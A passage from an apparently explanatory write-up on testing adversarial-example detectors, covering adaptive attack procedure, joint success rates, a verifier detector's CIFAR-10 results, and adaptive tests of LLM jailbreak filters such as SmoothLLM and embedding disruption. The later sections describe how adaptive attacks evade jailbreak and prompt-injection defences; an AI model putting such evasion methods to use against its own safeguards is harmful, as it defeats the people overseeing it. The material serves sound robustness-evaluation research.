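4. Handle steps without a useful gradient, such as rounding and JPEG compression. A common method runs the real step forwards but uses a smooth substitute, often no change at all, when calculating the gradient. The substitute has to resemble the real step. If it doesn't, use attacks that rely only on the model's outputs.
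5. Check that the attack can succeed at all. Increase the number of steps and restarts until the results stop changing. With an unlimited budget, the attack should succeed on almost every input. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty.
6. Report joint success, the share of attempts that stay within the budget, produce the wrong output and pass the detector.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) presents a stricter version of the fifth step. The evaluator slightly modifies the defended network so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then runs the same attack. If the attack can't find these examples, it is too weak for its failure on the original network to be evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. For a detector, the guaranteed adversarial example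 must also score below the detection threshold.

Joint success is necessary because an attack's two success rates don't determine it. Suppose a tester attacks 200 images and gets these counts:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| Correct label | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The attack fools the model on 70% of the 200 images and gets past the detector on 40%, but it does both on only 30 images (15%). Multiplying the two rates would give 28%, and joint success could be anywhere from 10% to 40% with the same two rates.

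Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, testing on more than MNIST, and releasing the code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the code was unavailable.

### A detector tested this way

Vashagh and Razavi-Far published an evaluation that follows much of this procedure in *Learning to Verify* (November 2026). Their detector runs a second network, the verifier, without perturbing the input, and flags the image if the verifier gives a low probability to the category the first network chose. They trained the verifier on attacks designed to fool both networks.

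For each test, they collected 1,000 attacked images that fooled the classifier into choosing a specified category, and checked that every change was within the budget. The attack's success rate against the classifier was at least 96.4%, so a weak attack doesn't explain the detections. They also attacked several standard detectors directly, each through its own score. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

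| Detector | AUROC | Successful attacks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.791 | 57.2% |
| Confidence | 0.027 | 99.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.006 | 100% |

The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.88 at the same budget in Kalita and Singh's test, where the attacker ignored the detector. The networks and the exact form of the score differ, but the contrast shows that 0.88 is a poor guide to how well the score detects attacks designed to evade it.

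The verifier was much better than the alternatives, but more than half of the successful attacks still got past it, and it flagged about 5.5% of ordinary images. Nearly all its advantage came from training on adaptive attacks. In one comparison, 53.8% of attacks got past the verifier with that training and 99.8% without it.

The results also depended on how the attacker measured the change. With a budget of 3.0 in Euclidean length, 95.6% of attacks passed on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but only 37.6% on STL-10. The size of the budget may explain part of this difference. Changing every value of an image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and about 5.2 for full-size STL-10 images, so a budget of 3.0 was larger than that change on CIFAR-10 but smaller on STL-10.

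### Adaptive tests of jailbreak filters

Joint success is harder to measure for a jailbreak filter. The prompt has to pass the filter, and the reply that the filter returns to the user has to answer the harmful request, so the tester has to judge that reply.

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against suffixes optimised on a surrogate, an approximation of the filter that gradient-based search could handle. These suffixes were no stronger than ones optimised against the undefended model. This is some evidence for the filter, but the surrogate may not have resembled it closely enough. Results on image smoothing from He and colleagues are a reason for caution, because their adaptive attack succeeded once they put the filter itself into the model they attacked.

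Lin and colleagues ran PAIR against the defended model as their adaptive test of disrupt-and-rectify, one of their two methods from May 2026. PAIR can adjust to what the filter lets through, but it isn't designed to exploit how the filter works. A low success rate for PAIR is therefore weaker evidence that the filter is robust than the failure of an attack designed for this filter would be.

An adaptive test of their other method, embedding disruption, has to state how many attempts the detector makes to disrupt each input. If an attacker finds a jailbreak that each independent attempt has only a 0.2% chance of disrupting, the jailbreak evades detection 90% of the time with 50 attempts and 55% of the time with 300. The tester should measure false alarms with the same number of attempts.

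Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most had shown rates near zero in their original evaluations.
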